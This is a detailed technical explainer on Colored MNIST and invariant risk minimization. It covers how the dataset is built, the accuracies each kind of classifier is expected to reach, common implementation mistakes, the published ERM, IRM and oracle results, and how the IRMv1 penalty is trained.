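# Colored MNIST as a test of invariance-based learning

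## What the Colored MNIST experiment asks

Colored MNIST is an image-classification task that tests whether a learning method can ignore a clue that works during training but fails afterwards. A model receives a handwritten digit in red or green and must predict a label, 0 or 1, which depends mostly on whether the digit is small (0 to 4) or large (5 to 9). In the training images, color matches the label more often than the digit's shape does. In the test images, the link between color and label reverses, so a model that relies on color gets most of them wrong.

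Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method they proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They reported that ordinary training scored about 17% on the test images, well below the 50% that guessing would give. IRM scored about 67%, close to the 73% of a model that saw the same images in grayscale.

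The task has held up better than IRM. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) counts it among the standard tasks of DomainBed, a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar kinds of data, and *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) tests a new method on it. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority over ordinary training was "limited". *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) and *Learning from Failure* (2020) use the name "Colored MNIST" for a different task, with ten digit classes and ten colors. Here the name always means the two-color, two-class task.

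### Digits that someone has shuffled

Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits that researchers have used to test classifiers since the 1990s. A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to lower its loss, a measure of how far those probabilities are from the true labels. Researchers then test the classifier on images that were not used in training.

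A good score on that check indicates good results later only if the later images come from the same distribution as the training images, meaning that the two sets are statistically similar. MNIST meets this condition because its makers mixed scans from two quite different groups of writers, US Census Bureau employees and high school students, until the training and test sets held a similar blend. Such mixing is common, and Bottou (2020) remarks in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" Arjovsky and colleagues regard the practice as a loss because, once the records are shuffled, nobody can tell which patterns held for every group of writers and which held only for some.

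"Invariant Risk Minimization" motivates the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Suppose that most photographs of cows in a collection show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on the collection can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

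The background in these pictures is a spurious feature, a property of the input whose link to the label changes from one situation to another. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its link to the label stays the same wherever the photograph is taken. In Colored MNIST, color corresponds to the background, and the digit's shape corresponds to the animal's shape.

The analogy is imperfect, as Arjovsky (2021) explains in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. A cow's shape always identifies it as a cow, while the green background is right perhaps 90% of the time, so ordinary training would come to prefer shape given unlimited photographs and a large enough network. In Colored MNIST, the makers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so shape is right 75% of the time, while color is right for 80% or 90% of the training images. Ordinary training would therefore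 prefer color, even with more images of the same sort. Bottou acknowledges that many real problems are different, because human annotators try to label what is actually in the picture.

### Why one training set is not enough

A single dataset can't show that color is spurious. If color matches the label in 90% of the images, it predicts the label very well, and a method that uses it is behaving correctly by the only standard available. A second dataset in which the match rate is 80% provides evidence that color is spurious, because it shows that the relationship between color and label can change.

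Each such dataset is an environment, meaning data collected or generated under one fixed condition. In the cow example, one environment might contain photographs from a country where 80% of cows stand on pasture, and another might contain photographs from a country where 90% do. In Colored MNIST, the fixed condition is how often color and label agree. They agree 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

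Bottou gives the more natural example of recognizing when someone is making a phone call. In still photographs, a person near a phone is usually on a call, so a classifier can do well by detecting only phones and people. Films have the same bias, but they also contain frames from just before and after the call, where the person and phone are both in view but nobody is talking. Seeing a person and a phone together therefore predicts a call well in both collections, but less well in films, and that difference is the learner's only evidence that it shouldn't rely on this cue.

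Colored MNIST is a rather demanding test of a learning method. Color predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, and its accuracy differs by only ten percentage points between them. From that difference alone, the method has to learn to ignore color entirely.

### What ordinary training does with the two environments

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the training data and chooses a predictor to minimize average loss on the pool. The risk Rₑ(f) of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss on data from that environment. When the environments are of equal size, ERM minimizes the sum of Rₑ(f) over the training environments. This sum has no term for how the risk differs between environments, so the resulting predictor relies mainly on color, the stronger clue in the pooled data.

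Arjovsky grants that ERM would be about the best available choice for average performance if future environments came from the same source as the training environments and we knew nothing else about them. But the theory behind ERM doesn't cover a test environment unlike all the training ones.

Minimizing the error in the worst training environment instead of the average does not fix the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to the worst-case problem also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing some weighted average of the training errors, with nonnegative weights. Any such average of the 80% and 90% environments behaves like an environment between 80% and 90%, where color is still the better clue. The test environment, at 10%, is far outside that range.

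### The IRM principle

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. The goal is to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment and, among such representations, to choose one that predicts well.

Comparing a representation Φ that keeps only color with one that keeps only shape shows what the invariance principle rules out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, a 2021 analysis of IRM, uses this simplification, reducing each image to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the color. If Φ keeps only the color, a red image has label 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and about 90% in the other, so the best probability to assign differs and no single classifier is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only the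 digit group, a large digit has label 1 about 75% of the time in both environments, so one classifier can be optimal in both.

The best decision from color is the same in both training environments, which is to predict 1 for red and 0 for green. Only the appropriate confidence differs. The principle excludes color because the loss depends on the predicted probabilities; if the loss only counted right and wrong answers, color would satisfy the principle. The requirement of good prediction also matters, because a representation that discards the whole image is useless but still allows one classifier to be optimal everywhere.

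Bottou explains in general why invariance across training environments where color and label agree 80% and 90% of the time can extend to a test environment where they agree 10% of the time, and in Colored MNIST the arithmetic is exact. The test environment equals eight times the 80% environment minus seven times the 90% environment, because 8 × 0.80 − 7 × 0.90 = 0.10. Risks combine in the same way, so if a small change to the classifier makes no first-order difference to the risk in either training environment, it makes none in the test environment either. With the usual convex losses, the classifier is then optimal there as well. Averaging the training environments cannot produce the test environment, since that would take a negative weight, but this first-order condition carries over to any combination of the training environments, including those with negative weights, as long as it holds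 in each one separately.

### The penalty that stands in for the principle

Taken literally, the principle is expensive to follow. Every candidate representation calls for a fresh search for the best classifier in each environment, one optimization nested inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical approximation, IRMv1, which chooses Φ to minimize

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ]

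The sum runs over the training environments. In this version, Φ is the entire network, which takes an image and outputs a single number. A positive number favors label 1, a negative number favors label 0, and a number farther from zero means more confidence. The first term, Rₑ(Φ), is the ordinary loss in environment e, so the formula is ERM when λ is zero.

The second term, the penalty, is new. Here w is now just a multiplier on the network's output. It is always 1, so it changes no prediction, and it is included only to measure how the loss would change if w changed slightly. Rₑ(w·Φ) is the loss in environment e after multiplying every output by w, and ∇_{w|w=1} gives the slope of that loss at w = 1. Squaring the slope makes upward and downward slopes count equally. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

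If the slope is not zero in an environment, rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss there. A negative slope means the predictions are underconfident, and multiplying the outputs by slightly more than 1 would lower the loss. A positive slope means they are overconfident, and shrinking the outputs would lower it. When the slope is zero in every environment, no multiplier other than 1 would lower the loss in any of them, which is how Bottou interprets the penalty.

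Two idealized predictors show the mechanism at work. One uses only color and has trained on the pooled data, where color matches the label 85% of the time, so it assigns 85% probability to the label that the color suggests. The other uses only shape and assigns 75%. With the standard logarithmic loss, equal environments and equally common labels, a short calculation gives these values:

| Predictor | Loss, summed over both environments | Slope at 80% agreement | Slope at 90% agreement | Sum of squared slopes |
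|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 0.85 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.015 |
| Shape only | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The color-only predictor is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. On pooled data the two slopes cancel, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, which prevents this. But the resulting penalty is much smaller than the color-only predictor's advantage in ordinary loss, so λ has to exceed about 19 before the shape-only predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective in this comparison. Bottou describes the penalty in the real experiment as "tuned high", to the point where the penalty term was nearly zero by the end of training.

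The multiplier tests only whether rescaling the network's output would improve the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that this was a weaker requirement than the principle itself. A network that outputs zero for every image has a penalty of zero, so they rely on the ordinary loss to rule it out. They left open whether other predictors that are not invariant could keep both the penalty and the loss low.

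### Where the task came from, and why it is artificial

Bottou first presented the work in a keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019, two months before the paper appeared. In the abstract, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, Bottou (2019) asks whether a learner can find what several differently biased datasets have in common while ignoring how they differ. MIT Technology Review's report on the talk, *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*, described the colored digits as "purposely misleading".

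The word "causal" in Bottou's title refers to an older line of statistical work, which looked for the causes of an outcome by checking which variables predict it equally well under different conditions. Those methods chose among variables that had already been named and measured. An image consists only of pixels, and no single pixel causes a label, so Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would also learn the relevant variables. Colored MNIST has a causal order by construction. The digit's shape determines the label, and the label then determines the color, with random flips at each step.

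With photographs of cows, it is hard to tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from the grass, or how well a model that ignored the grass could do. Colored MNIST fixes how strongly shape and color each predict the label, so the best possible accuracy from shape alone is known in advance to be 75%. Removing the color eliminates the spurious feature, and an ordinary network trained on the resulting grayscale images provides a realistic target. Its accuracy is a little under 75% because it still has to learn digit shapes from noisy labels.

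## Building the dataset and working out the scores to expect

Researchers generate their own copies of Colored MNIST from MNIST with a few lines of code, so the copies differ in small ways. A mistake in the code can change the task without producing an error message. But the task is simple enough that researchers can calculate by hand what each kind of classifier should score, and a different score often reveals the mistake.

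### The recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues make each image in four steps:

1. Give the digit a class: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the class with probability 0.25. The result is the label, which the model has to predict.
3. Flip the label with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. The result is the color number.
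4. Paint the digit red if the color number is 1 and green if it is 0.

A handwritten 7 in the first training environment belongs to class 1, and its label is also 1 with probability 0.75. If the label flips to 0, the color is based on the flipped label, so the 7 is green with probability 0.8. The model is then trained on a green 7 labeled 0.

Red matches label 1 and green matches label 0. The color agreement rate is the share of images whose color matches the label. It equals one minus the flip probability in step 3, so it is 80% and 90% in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. The test environment is also called the reversed environment because color there usually matches the wrong label.

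### Image format and environment sizes

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The code released with IRM uses only the training images. It shuffles the first 50,000 and assigns them alternately to the two training environments, 25,000 each. The other 10,000 training images form the reversed environment. The code makes all the random flips once, before training starts, so each image keeps the same label and color throughout the run.

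To save computation, the code keeps every second row and column of pixels, which shrinks the images from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14. It then makes two copies of each image, one for the red channel and one for the green, and sets one to zero. The network receives 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 numbers between 0 and 1, the format that *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) also uses. MNIST's black background is zero in both channels, so only the pen strokes have a color. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a version that colors the background instead, which doesn't change the expected scores.

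The number and resolution of images vary between papers. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes its environments as exactly those of the IRM paper but gives 30,000 images for each training environment, the number you get by splitting MNIST's official training set in half. DomainBed divides all 70,000 images among its three environments and keeps them at 28 × 28. These differences don't change the expected scores, but two papers may report Colored MNIST results on different test digits and at different resolutions.

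Some versions of the dataset differ more. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) sorts digits into odd and even, but the arithmetic below still applies because it keeps the 25% noise and assigns color based on the noisy label. The arithmetic does not apply to *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026), which has six training environments of 5,000 images and a different rule for generating labels.

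### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

MNIST digits are easy to read, so without label noise, shape would predict the label almost perfectly. Color, at 80% or 90% accuracy, would be a weaker predictor, and ERM would probably rely more on shape. The noise in step 2 makes shape less predictive than color.

With a label noise rate of η, a classifier that reads every digit correctly gets 1 − η of the labels right. Color agrees with 85% of the labels in the pooled training data, so it is a better predictor than the digit when η exceeds 15%. For color to be the better predictor in each training environment separately, η has to exceed 20%. The standard noise rate is 25%, which is above both thresholds.

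Color has to be an imperfect predictor of the label in at least one training environment. If it matched the label 100% of the time in both, its agreement with the label would not vary between them, and the data would contain no sign that color was spurious. Shape has to predict the label even less accurately than color does.

The noise rate also has to be the same in every environment. If it were 25% in one and 10% in another, the link between shape and label would change too, and shape would no longer be an invariant feature.

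### Why color depends on the noisy label

In step 3, an implementer could easily start from the digit's class instead of its label when assigning color. The images would look much the same, but the task would no longer be difficult.

Color would then be a less reliable copy of the digit's class. In the first training environment, color would match the class 80% of the time, and the class matches the label 75% of the time, so color would match the label in 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of images. It would match in 70% of images in the second training environment and 30% at test. Shape would predict the label better than color in every environment, and once a model had identified the digit's class, color would add no information about the label. The best classifier on the pooled data would ignore color, so there would be no reason to expect ERM to fail.

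Because color depends on the noisy label, it carries information about whether the label flipped, unlike shape. The 7 above is green because its label flipped to 0, and the flip can't be detected from its shape.

### Why the two training environments differ

If the color agreement rate were 85% in both training environments, ERM would learn the same classifier as before, but the training data would contain no evidence against color for IRM to use.

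In the standard recipe, only the color agreement rate changes between environments. The mix of digits, the share of each label and the noise rate stay the same, which makes the task easier for some methods that compete with IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method which makes the network's outputs for each label similar across environments could, in principle, solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

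### Reducing each image to two bits

The expected scores follow from the two-bit version of the task in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, which keeps only the digit group and color of each image. That version starts from the label and treats both bits as noisy copies of it, with flip rates of 0.25 for digit group and 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 for color. This reverses the first two steps of the recipe, but it produces the same mixture of images if the two classes are equally common. They nearly are in MNIST, where about 51% of digits are between 0 and 4.

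The two flips are independent, so multiplying their probabilities shows how often each clue matches the label:

| Environment | Both match | Only shape matches | Only color matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% agreement | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% agreement | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Both, pooled | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |
| Reversed, 10% agreement | 7.5% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

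A shape-only classifier is right on the examples in the "both" and "only shape" columns, which add up to 75% in every row. A color-only classifier is right on the examples in the "both" and "only color" columns, which add up to 80%, 90%, 85% and 10% in the four rows. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* gives the same expected scores for the individual environments.

Shape and color indicate different labels in the two middle columns, so a model's score depends on which one it follows for those images. Suppose a model follows shape in a fraction a of these conflicts, chosen at random, and color in the rest. Its expected accuracy is 85 − 10a percent on the pooled training environments and 10 + 65a percent in the reversed test environment. Following shape half the time gives 80% and 42.5%. Switching completely from color to shape lowers training accuracy by 10 points and raises test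 accuracy by 65.

### What the best pooled classifier does

A classifier can combine the shape and color clues, and the best way is to add their log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Shape is right 75% of the time, so its odds are 3 to 1 and its log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10. On the pooled data, color is right 85% of the time, so its odds are 17 to 3 and its log-odds are about 1.73. Adding them is valid because, once the label is known, color gives no further information about shape.

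When the clues agree, the total is 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. When they disagree, color wins by 1.73 − 1.10 = 0.64 before rounding, which corresponds to 65%. The same calculation for each environment gives the probability that the label is 1, given the digit group and the color:

| Digit and color | Pooled training data | 80% agreement | 90% agreement | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
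| Large, red | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.964 | 0.250 |
| Small, red | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.750 | 0.036 |
| Large, green | 0.346 | 0.429 | 0.250 | 0.964 |
| Small, green | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.750 |

The pooled column gives the scores of the classifier that ERM would learn with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. This classifier predicts 1 for every red image and 0 for every green one. Shape affects its confidence but never its decision, so it scores the same as a color-only classifier, 85% on the pooled training environments and 10% in the reversed test environment. A real network trained on limited data may not learn this classifier, so its test score can be somewhat higher.

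*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives the same four pooled values on a scale from −1 to +1 and also calculates the loss that results from the classifier's misplaced confidence. In the reversed environment, the classifier's squared loss, which is half the average squared error on that scale, is 0.985. A shape-only classifier with the right confidence has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. A model that ignores the image and gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.5, so it would do better than the pooled classifier in the reversed environment.

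The table also shows that the probability of label 1 changes much more between the two training environments when shape and color conflict. It rises from 0.571 to 0.750 for a small red digit, where they conflict, but only from 0.923 to 0.964 for a large red digit, where they agree. Conflicting images, which provide the stronger evidence against color, make up 35% of one training environment and 30% of the other. Apart from the predictor that ignores the image, only the shape-only classifier satisfies the IRM principle for every color agreement rate in the two-bit task.

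The 75% limit applies to classifiers that use only shape. A classifier that used color backwards, predicting 0 for red and 1 for green, would score 90% in the reversed environment. It would score only 15% on the pooled training data, so training for accuracy would not favor this rule. A test score clearly above 75% is therefore a reason to check for a bug or for hyperparameters tuned on the reversed environment.

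### Checking a new copy

Most mistakes show up in simple counts, before any training. The counting code needs access to each digit's class, its label and its color. In an environment of 10,000 images or more, random variation should rarely move any of these percentages by more than about one point:

- The label differs from the class in 25% of images, in all three environments.
- The color matches the label in 80%, 90% and 10% of images.
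- The color matches the class in 65%, 70% and 30% of images.
- Every image has one channel that is entirely zero.

A useful next step is to train the grayscale oracle, an ordinary network that sees the images without color. It should score a little below 75% on new images from any environment. ERM on the colored images should do well in training and fall far below 50% in the reversed environment. These expected scores apply to images the network has not trained on. Accuracy on the training images can exceed the expected 85%, because a large network can memorize individual flipped labels. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* reports that ERM reached close to 100% accuracy on the training images.

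Several mistakes leave recognizable numbers behind. Where three figures appear together, they refer to the 80%, 90% and reversed environments in that order, and the scores assume an ideal model:

| Mistake | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Drawing color from the class instead of the label | Color matches the label in 65%, 70% and 30% of images; ERM scores 75% everywhere |
| Leaving out the label noise | The grayscale oracle scores close to 100% everywhere |
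| Scoring predictions against the class instead of the label | Shape-only scores 100% everywhere; color-only scores 65%, 70% and 30% |
| Shuffling images and labels in different orders | The grayscale oracle scores about 50%; color-only still scores 80%, 90% and 10% |
| Using a flip probability of 0.1 at test instead of 0.9 | ERM scores 90% at test |
| Letting color show through in the grayscale images | The supposed oracle scores about 85% in training and 10% at test |
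| Using the same random numbers for both flips | Color matches the class in 95%, 85% and 35% of images |

The shuffling mistake is easy to make because the released code shuffles the images and the labels separately. One line resets the random number generator between the two shuffles so that both end up in the same order, and leaving it out destroys the link between shape and label.

Converting the images to grayscale with a standard image library can let a network still distinguish the colors, because the usual formula gives green nearly twice the weight of red and so makes green digits brighter. The released code avoids this by adding the red and green channels together. Since one is always zero, the sum is the original gray image.

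The hardest mistake to spot is reusing random numbers, which can happen when a programmer resets the generator to the same seed before each flip. Labels still flip 25% of the time and color still matches the label at the intended rates, so shape-only and color-only classifiers get the expected scores. But the flips are no longer independent. In the training environments, every image whose color flips also has a flipped label, so whenever shape and color disagree, color is right. Only comparing color with the digit's class exposes the problem.

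The released code reverses the paper's class labels, using 1 for the digits 0 to 4, but this doesn't change the expected accuracies. Neither does swapping red and green, as long as the swap covers all three environments.

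## The first reported results and how to read them

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues trained three kinds of model on Colored MNIST: one with ERM, one with IRM, and the grayscale oracle. All three are multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks that treat an image as a list of numbers and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The paper *Fishr* (2021), which reused the IRM code to test a different penalty, reports that the network has three layers of weights and 390 units in each hidden layer, for a total of about 306,000 adjustable numbers, or six per training image.

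"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports each model's mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten training runs, in percent. The last two rows of the table are theoretical values for comparison.

| Model | Training environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Grayscale oracle | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75 | 75 |
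| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The released code draws new label and color flips for every run, so the standard deviations reflect randomness in both the data and the training. For a model that uses only shape, new flips alone would move the test score by about 0.4 points, which accounts for all of the oracle's variation. IRM's test score varies six times as much, so its ten runs must have produced networks that behave differently. A single run could easily score 64% or 70%. The ten-run average is more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, although IRM's settings were chosen using the test environment.

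### ERM learns the color and some of the noise

With unlimited data, ERM should score 85% in training and 10% at test. The actual network scored higher on both, but neither result indicates success.

A rule that uses only color and digit group can be expected to score at most 85% on the pooled training data, and with 50,000 images, chance would rarely add more than a few tenths of a point. The network's extra 2.4 points amount to about 1,200 images whose labels it could only have learned from details of the individual image, such as an oddly drawn 4. It therefore fitted some of the label noise, which raised its score because the code measures training accuracy on the same images used to train the network.

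If the network recognizes digits perfectly, ERM's test accuracy of 17.1% corresponds to following shape in about 11% of the images where shape and color conflict. Memorization may be partly responsible, because fitting a training image with a misleading color requires some use of the strokes, and some of what the network learns that way could carry over to new digits. Two reruns are consistent with this. ERM scored 86.4% in training and 14.0% at test in *Fishr*, and 91.1% and 23.7% in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which trained the network for longer and without weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting. These are only three results under different settings, but they give a reason not to treat a higher ERM test score as progress toward ignoring color.

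ERM learned the digits' shapes despite its poor test score. *Fishr* also tested its ERM network on grayscale versions of the test digits, where it scored 71.0%, compared with 14.0% on the colored ones. When color was present, the network's predictions followed color rather than shape, as the ideal pooled classifier's would.

### The grayscale oracle

The oracle receives the sum of the red and green channels, so its input is 196 gray values instead of 392 color values. Since this input contains no color information, the oracle's accuracy should be the same in every environment, and the two measured scores differ by only half a point.

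The oracle is a fairer target for IRM than the theoretical 75%, because it learns from the same limited set of images and noisy labels. It isn't a competing method, though, because someone who already knew that color was the spurious feature removed it by hand, whereas IRM has to learn this from the data. Removing the spurious feature would be harder in photographs of cows, where it is the pasture in the background.

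The oracle's score can be converted into a measure of how well it reads digits. Suppose a model ignores color and identifies the digit's class, small or large, with accuracy d. It gets the label right if it reads the class correctly and the label did not flip, or if it misreads the class and the label did flip. Its expected score on new images is therefore

0.75d + 0.25(1 − d) = 0.25 + 0.5d

A score of 73.0% gives d = 0.96, so the oracle misclassifies about one digit in 25. By the same formula, label noise makes the difference in score between two models that don't use color half the difference in how often they recognize the digit's class. If two such models differ by six points on Colored MNIST, they differ by twelve points in recognition.

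The oracle's score also depends on the setup. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), a grayscale network scored only 71.4%, which gives d = 0.93. The same paper's grayscale network scored 74.7%, close to the 75% limit, on a version of the task that uses pictures of clothing. A new method should therefore be compared with an oracle trained on the same copy of the data with the same kind of network.

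### Why IRM falls short of the oracle

Arjovsky and colleagues write that the oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly". That is reasonable compared with ERM's failure, since IRM closes about 89% of the gap between ERM's test score and the oracle's. But the phrase understates the remaining difference, which is 6.1 points, more than seven times its standard error. If IRM ignored color completely, its 66.9% would give d = 0.84, meaning that it misread 16% of the digits, four times as many as the oracle.

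But IRM probably doesn't ignore color completely. A model that did would score about the same in every environment, unless it had memorized training labels, and IRM scores 3.9 points higher in training than at test. Following color is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, so following it on 1% of images adds 0.75 points to the gap. If color explains the whole gap, IRM follows it on about 5% of images. The rest of its score then implies d = 0.90, and color and weaker digit reading each account for about half of IRM's shortfall against the oracle.

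Color may not explain the whole gap, because the IRM network could also have memorized some training labels. Two later papers tested trained networks on altered images to see what they had learned. In the *Fishr* rerun, IRM scored 71.0% in training, 65.6% in the reversed environment and 66.1% on grayscale digits. Removing the misleading color raised its score by only half a point, so by this test nearly all of the shortfall comes from reading digits less well. But the network was trained on red and green images, so the unfamiliar grayscale ones may have lowered its score.

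*Gradient Starvation* did the opposite and removed the digit, leaving only a color that usually matched the wrong label. ERM scored 9.4% on these blank images, as expected of a model that follows color. IRM scored 49.6%, and the paper concludes that it ignores color altogether. The test is coarse because, if the blank images have no strokes at all, there are only two inputs, one red and one green, and a network can score only about 10%, 50% or 90%. A network that gave label 1 a slightly higher probability for red than for green, but still predicted 0 for both, would score about 50%. That small difference could still decide its prediction for a hard-to-read digit.

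This table converts the scores into digit-reading accuracy:

| Network and test images | Score | Implied accuracy d |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale oracle, 2019 | 73.0% | 0.96 |
| Grayscale network, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* | 71.4% | 0.93 |
| ERM network on grayscale digits, *Fishr* | 71.0% | 0.92 |
| IRM on colored digits, 2019, assuming it ignores color | 66.9% | 0.84 |
| IRM network on grayscale digits, *Fishr* | 66.1% | 0.82 |

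Under each of these interpretations, IRM recognizes digits less well than the oracle, with d between 0.82 and 0.90. More surprisingly, it also scored lower than the ERM network on grayscale digits in the *Fishr* rerun. The penalty seems to have reduced the network's use of color but also made it somewhat worse at recognizing shape.

### Plotting invariance

Accuracy measures only how often a network is right, but the IRM principle concerns probabilities, so Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how each network's output relates to the label. The output is a single number, h, which is positive when the network favors label 1. For each environment, they drew a curve of P(y=1|h), the share of images with output h that have label 1.

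If the curves for all environments coincide, a given output of h corresponds to the same label probability in each, so one classifier on top of h can be optimal in all of them, as the IRM principle requires. Otherwise, the best probability to assign to an output depends on which environment the image came from.

The ideal pooled classifier is an example of failure. It gives every small red digit an output of 0.64, which means a 65% probability of label 1. The true share of label 1 among these digits is 57% in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 4% in the reversed one, so the curves are far apart at that output. An ideal shape-only classifier has only two outputs, +1.10 and −1.10. In every environment, 75% of the digits at +1.10 and 25% of those at −1.10 have label 1, so its curves coincide.

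In the published plots, the IRM network's curves for the different environments lie closer together than the ERM network's, whether one compares only the training environments or all three. The IRM curves still separate, particularly at extreme values of the output h. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that small samples are the cause, because few images receive extreme outputs, which makes small differences between the training environments hard to estimate and therefore hard to remove.

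A rough calculation supports them. For large red digits, whose shape and color agree, the ideal pooled classifier's output is extreme, and 92% of the images have label 1 in one training environment and 96% in the other. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 250 such images from each environment. For small red digits, whose shape and color disagree, the shares are 57% and 75%, and about 55 images from each environment are enough.

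The penalty itself may also be responsible. With the logarithmic loss, the slope that IRMv1 squares in environment e is the average over images of

h × [σ(h) − P(y=1|h, e)]

where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) is the probability that the network assigns to label 1. The bracket is the gap between the predicted probability and the plotted curve. IRMv1 pushes only the average of these weighted gaps toward zero, so a gap at one output can cancel a gap at another. Even with unlimited data, the penalty could be zero while the curves differ.

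The IRM principle itself allows much less reliance on color. Arjovsky (2021) proves that, in a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST, a representation that gives identical curves in two training environments must discard color, except for pairs of color agreement rates that together have probability zero. The theorem assumes exact probabilities and exactly matching curves. The 2019 network had neither, so its remaining differences don't contradict the theorem.

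The plots also show that P(y=1|h) sometimes has a shape that no linear classifier on top of h could produce. Multiplying h by a constant can stretch or squeeze the S-shaped curve σ(h) but can't add a bend elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a penalty that tests more flexible classifiers might help.

Later work connects these plots to calibration. When a calibrated classifier gives a set of images a 70% probability of label 1, 70% of them have that label. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves a correspondence between invariant classifiers and classifiers that are calibrated in every environment. It also notes that calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) uses consistent calibration as a measure of invariance and finds that variants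 of IRM with similar test accuracy can differ in calibration.

### Another kind of matching that would also work

IRM is designed to match P(y|h), the probability of each label given the output. Some methods from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from one data source to another, instead match P(h|y), the distribution of outputs among images with the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues say these methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does.

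The reason is Bayes' rule, which gives P(y|h) in terms of P(h|y) and the overall share of each label. That share is the same in every Colored MNIST environment, so if P(h|y) matches, P(y|h) matches too. The condition excludes color, because 80% of images with label 1 are red in one training environment and 90% in the other. It allows shape, because 75% of images with label 1 show a large digit in both. The matching must be done separately for each label. About half of all images are red in every environment, so a method that compared only the overall distribution of outputs would not detect a network that used color alone.

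The equivalence no longer holds if the mix of digits differs between environments. If large digits made up 70% of one environment instead of half, with label noise still at 25%, a large digit would still have label 1 in 75% of cases. Shape would therefore remain an invariant feature, and IRM could use it. But the share of large digits among images with label 1 would rise from 75% to 87.5%, so a method that required P(h|y) to match across environments would reject shape along with color.

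## Training with the IRM penalty and what goes wrong

IRM's score of 67% on the reversed environment depends on when the penalty takes effect. The released code trains almost exactly like ERM for 190 steps, then raises the penalty weight so high that the ordinary loss barely affects training. If the penalty dominates from the start, the network tends to give every image the same output. If it takes effect too late, the network has already memorized its training images, and the penalty no longer detects its use of color.

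### One run of the released code

The code trains the same three-layer network as before, with a single output, h. Each of the 501 training steps uses all 50,000 training images at once. The optimizer is Adam, which scales its updates by a running record of how large recent gradients were. In pseudocode, a run looks like this:

```
draw new label and color flips; build the environments
create a network: 392 inputs -> 390 units -> 390 units -> 1 output

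for step = 0 to 500:
    for each training environment e:
        h        = network(images in e)
        loss[e]  = average log loss of h against the labels
        slope[e] = average of h * (sigmoid(h) - label)

    lambda = 1 if step < 190, otherwise 91257
    total  = average(loss)
             + 0.0011 * (sum of squared network parameters)
             + lambda * average(slope^2)
    if lambda > 1: total = total / lambda

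    update the network with Adam, learning rate 0.00049
```

The numbers are not round because they come from a random search over settings. A later adaptation of the code uses 191,257 as the final penalty weight. With either value, the penalty far outweighs the ordinary loss.

The pseudocode writes the slope out in full. The released code computes it by automatic differentiation, where a mistake can go unnoticed. In PyTorch, the library the code uses, the programmer must set `create_graph=True` to get a slope that can itself be differentiated. Without that option, the program still prints a penalty, but the penalty has no influence on the network, so the run is really ERM.

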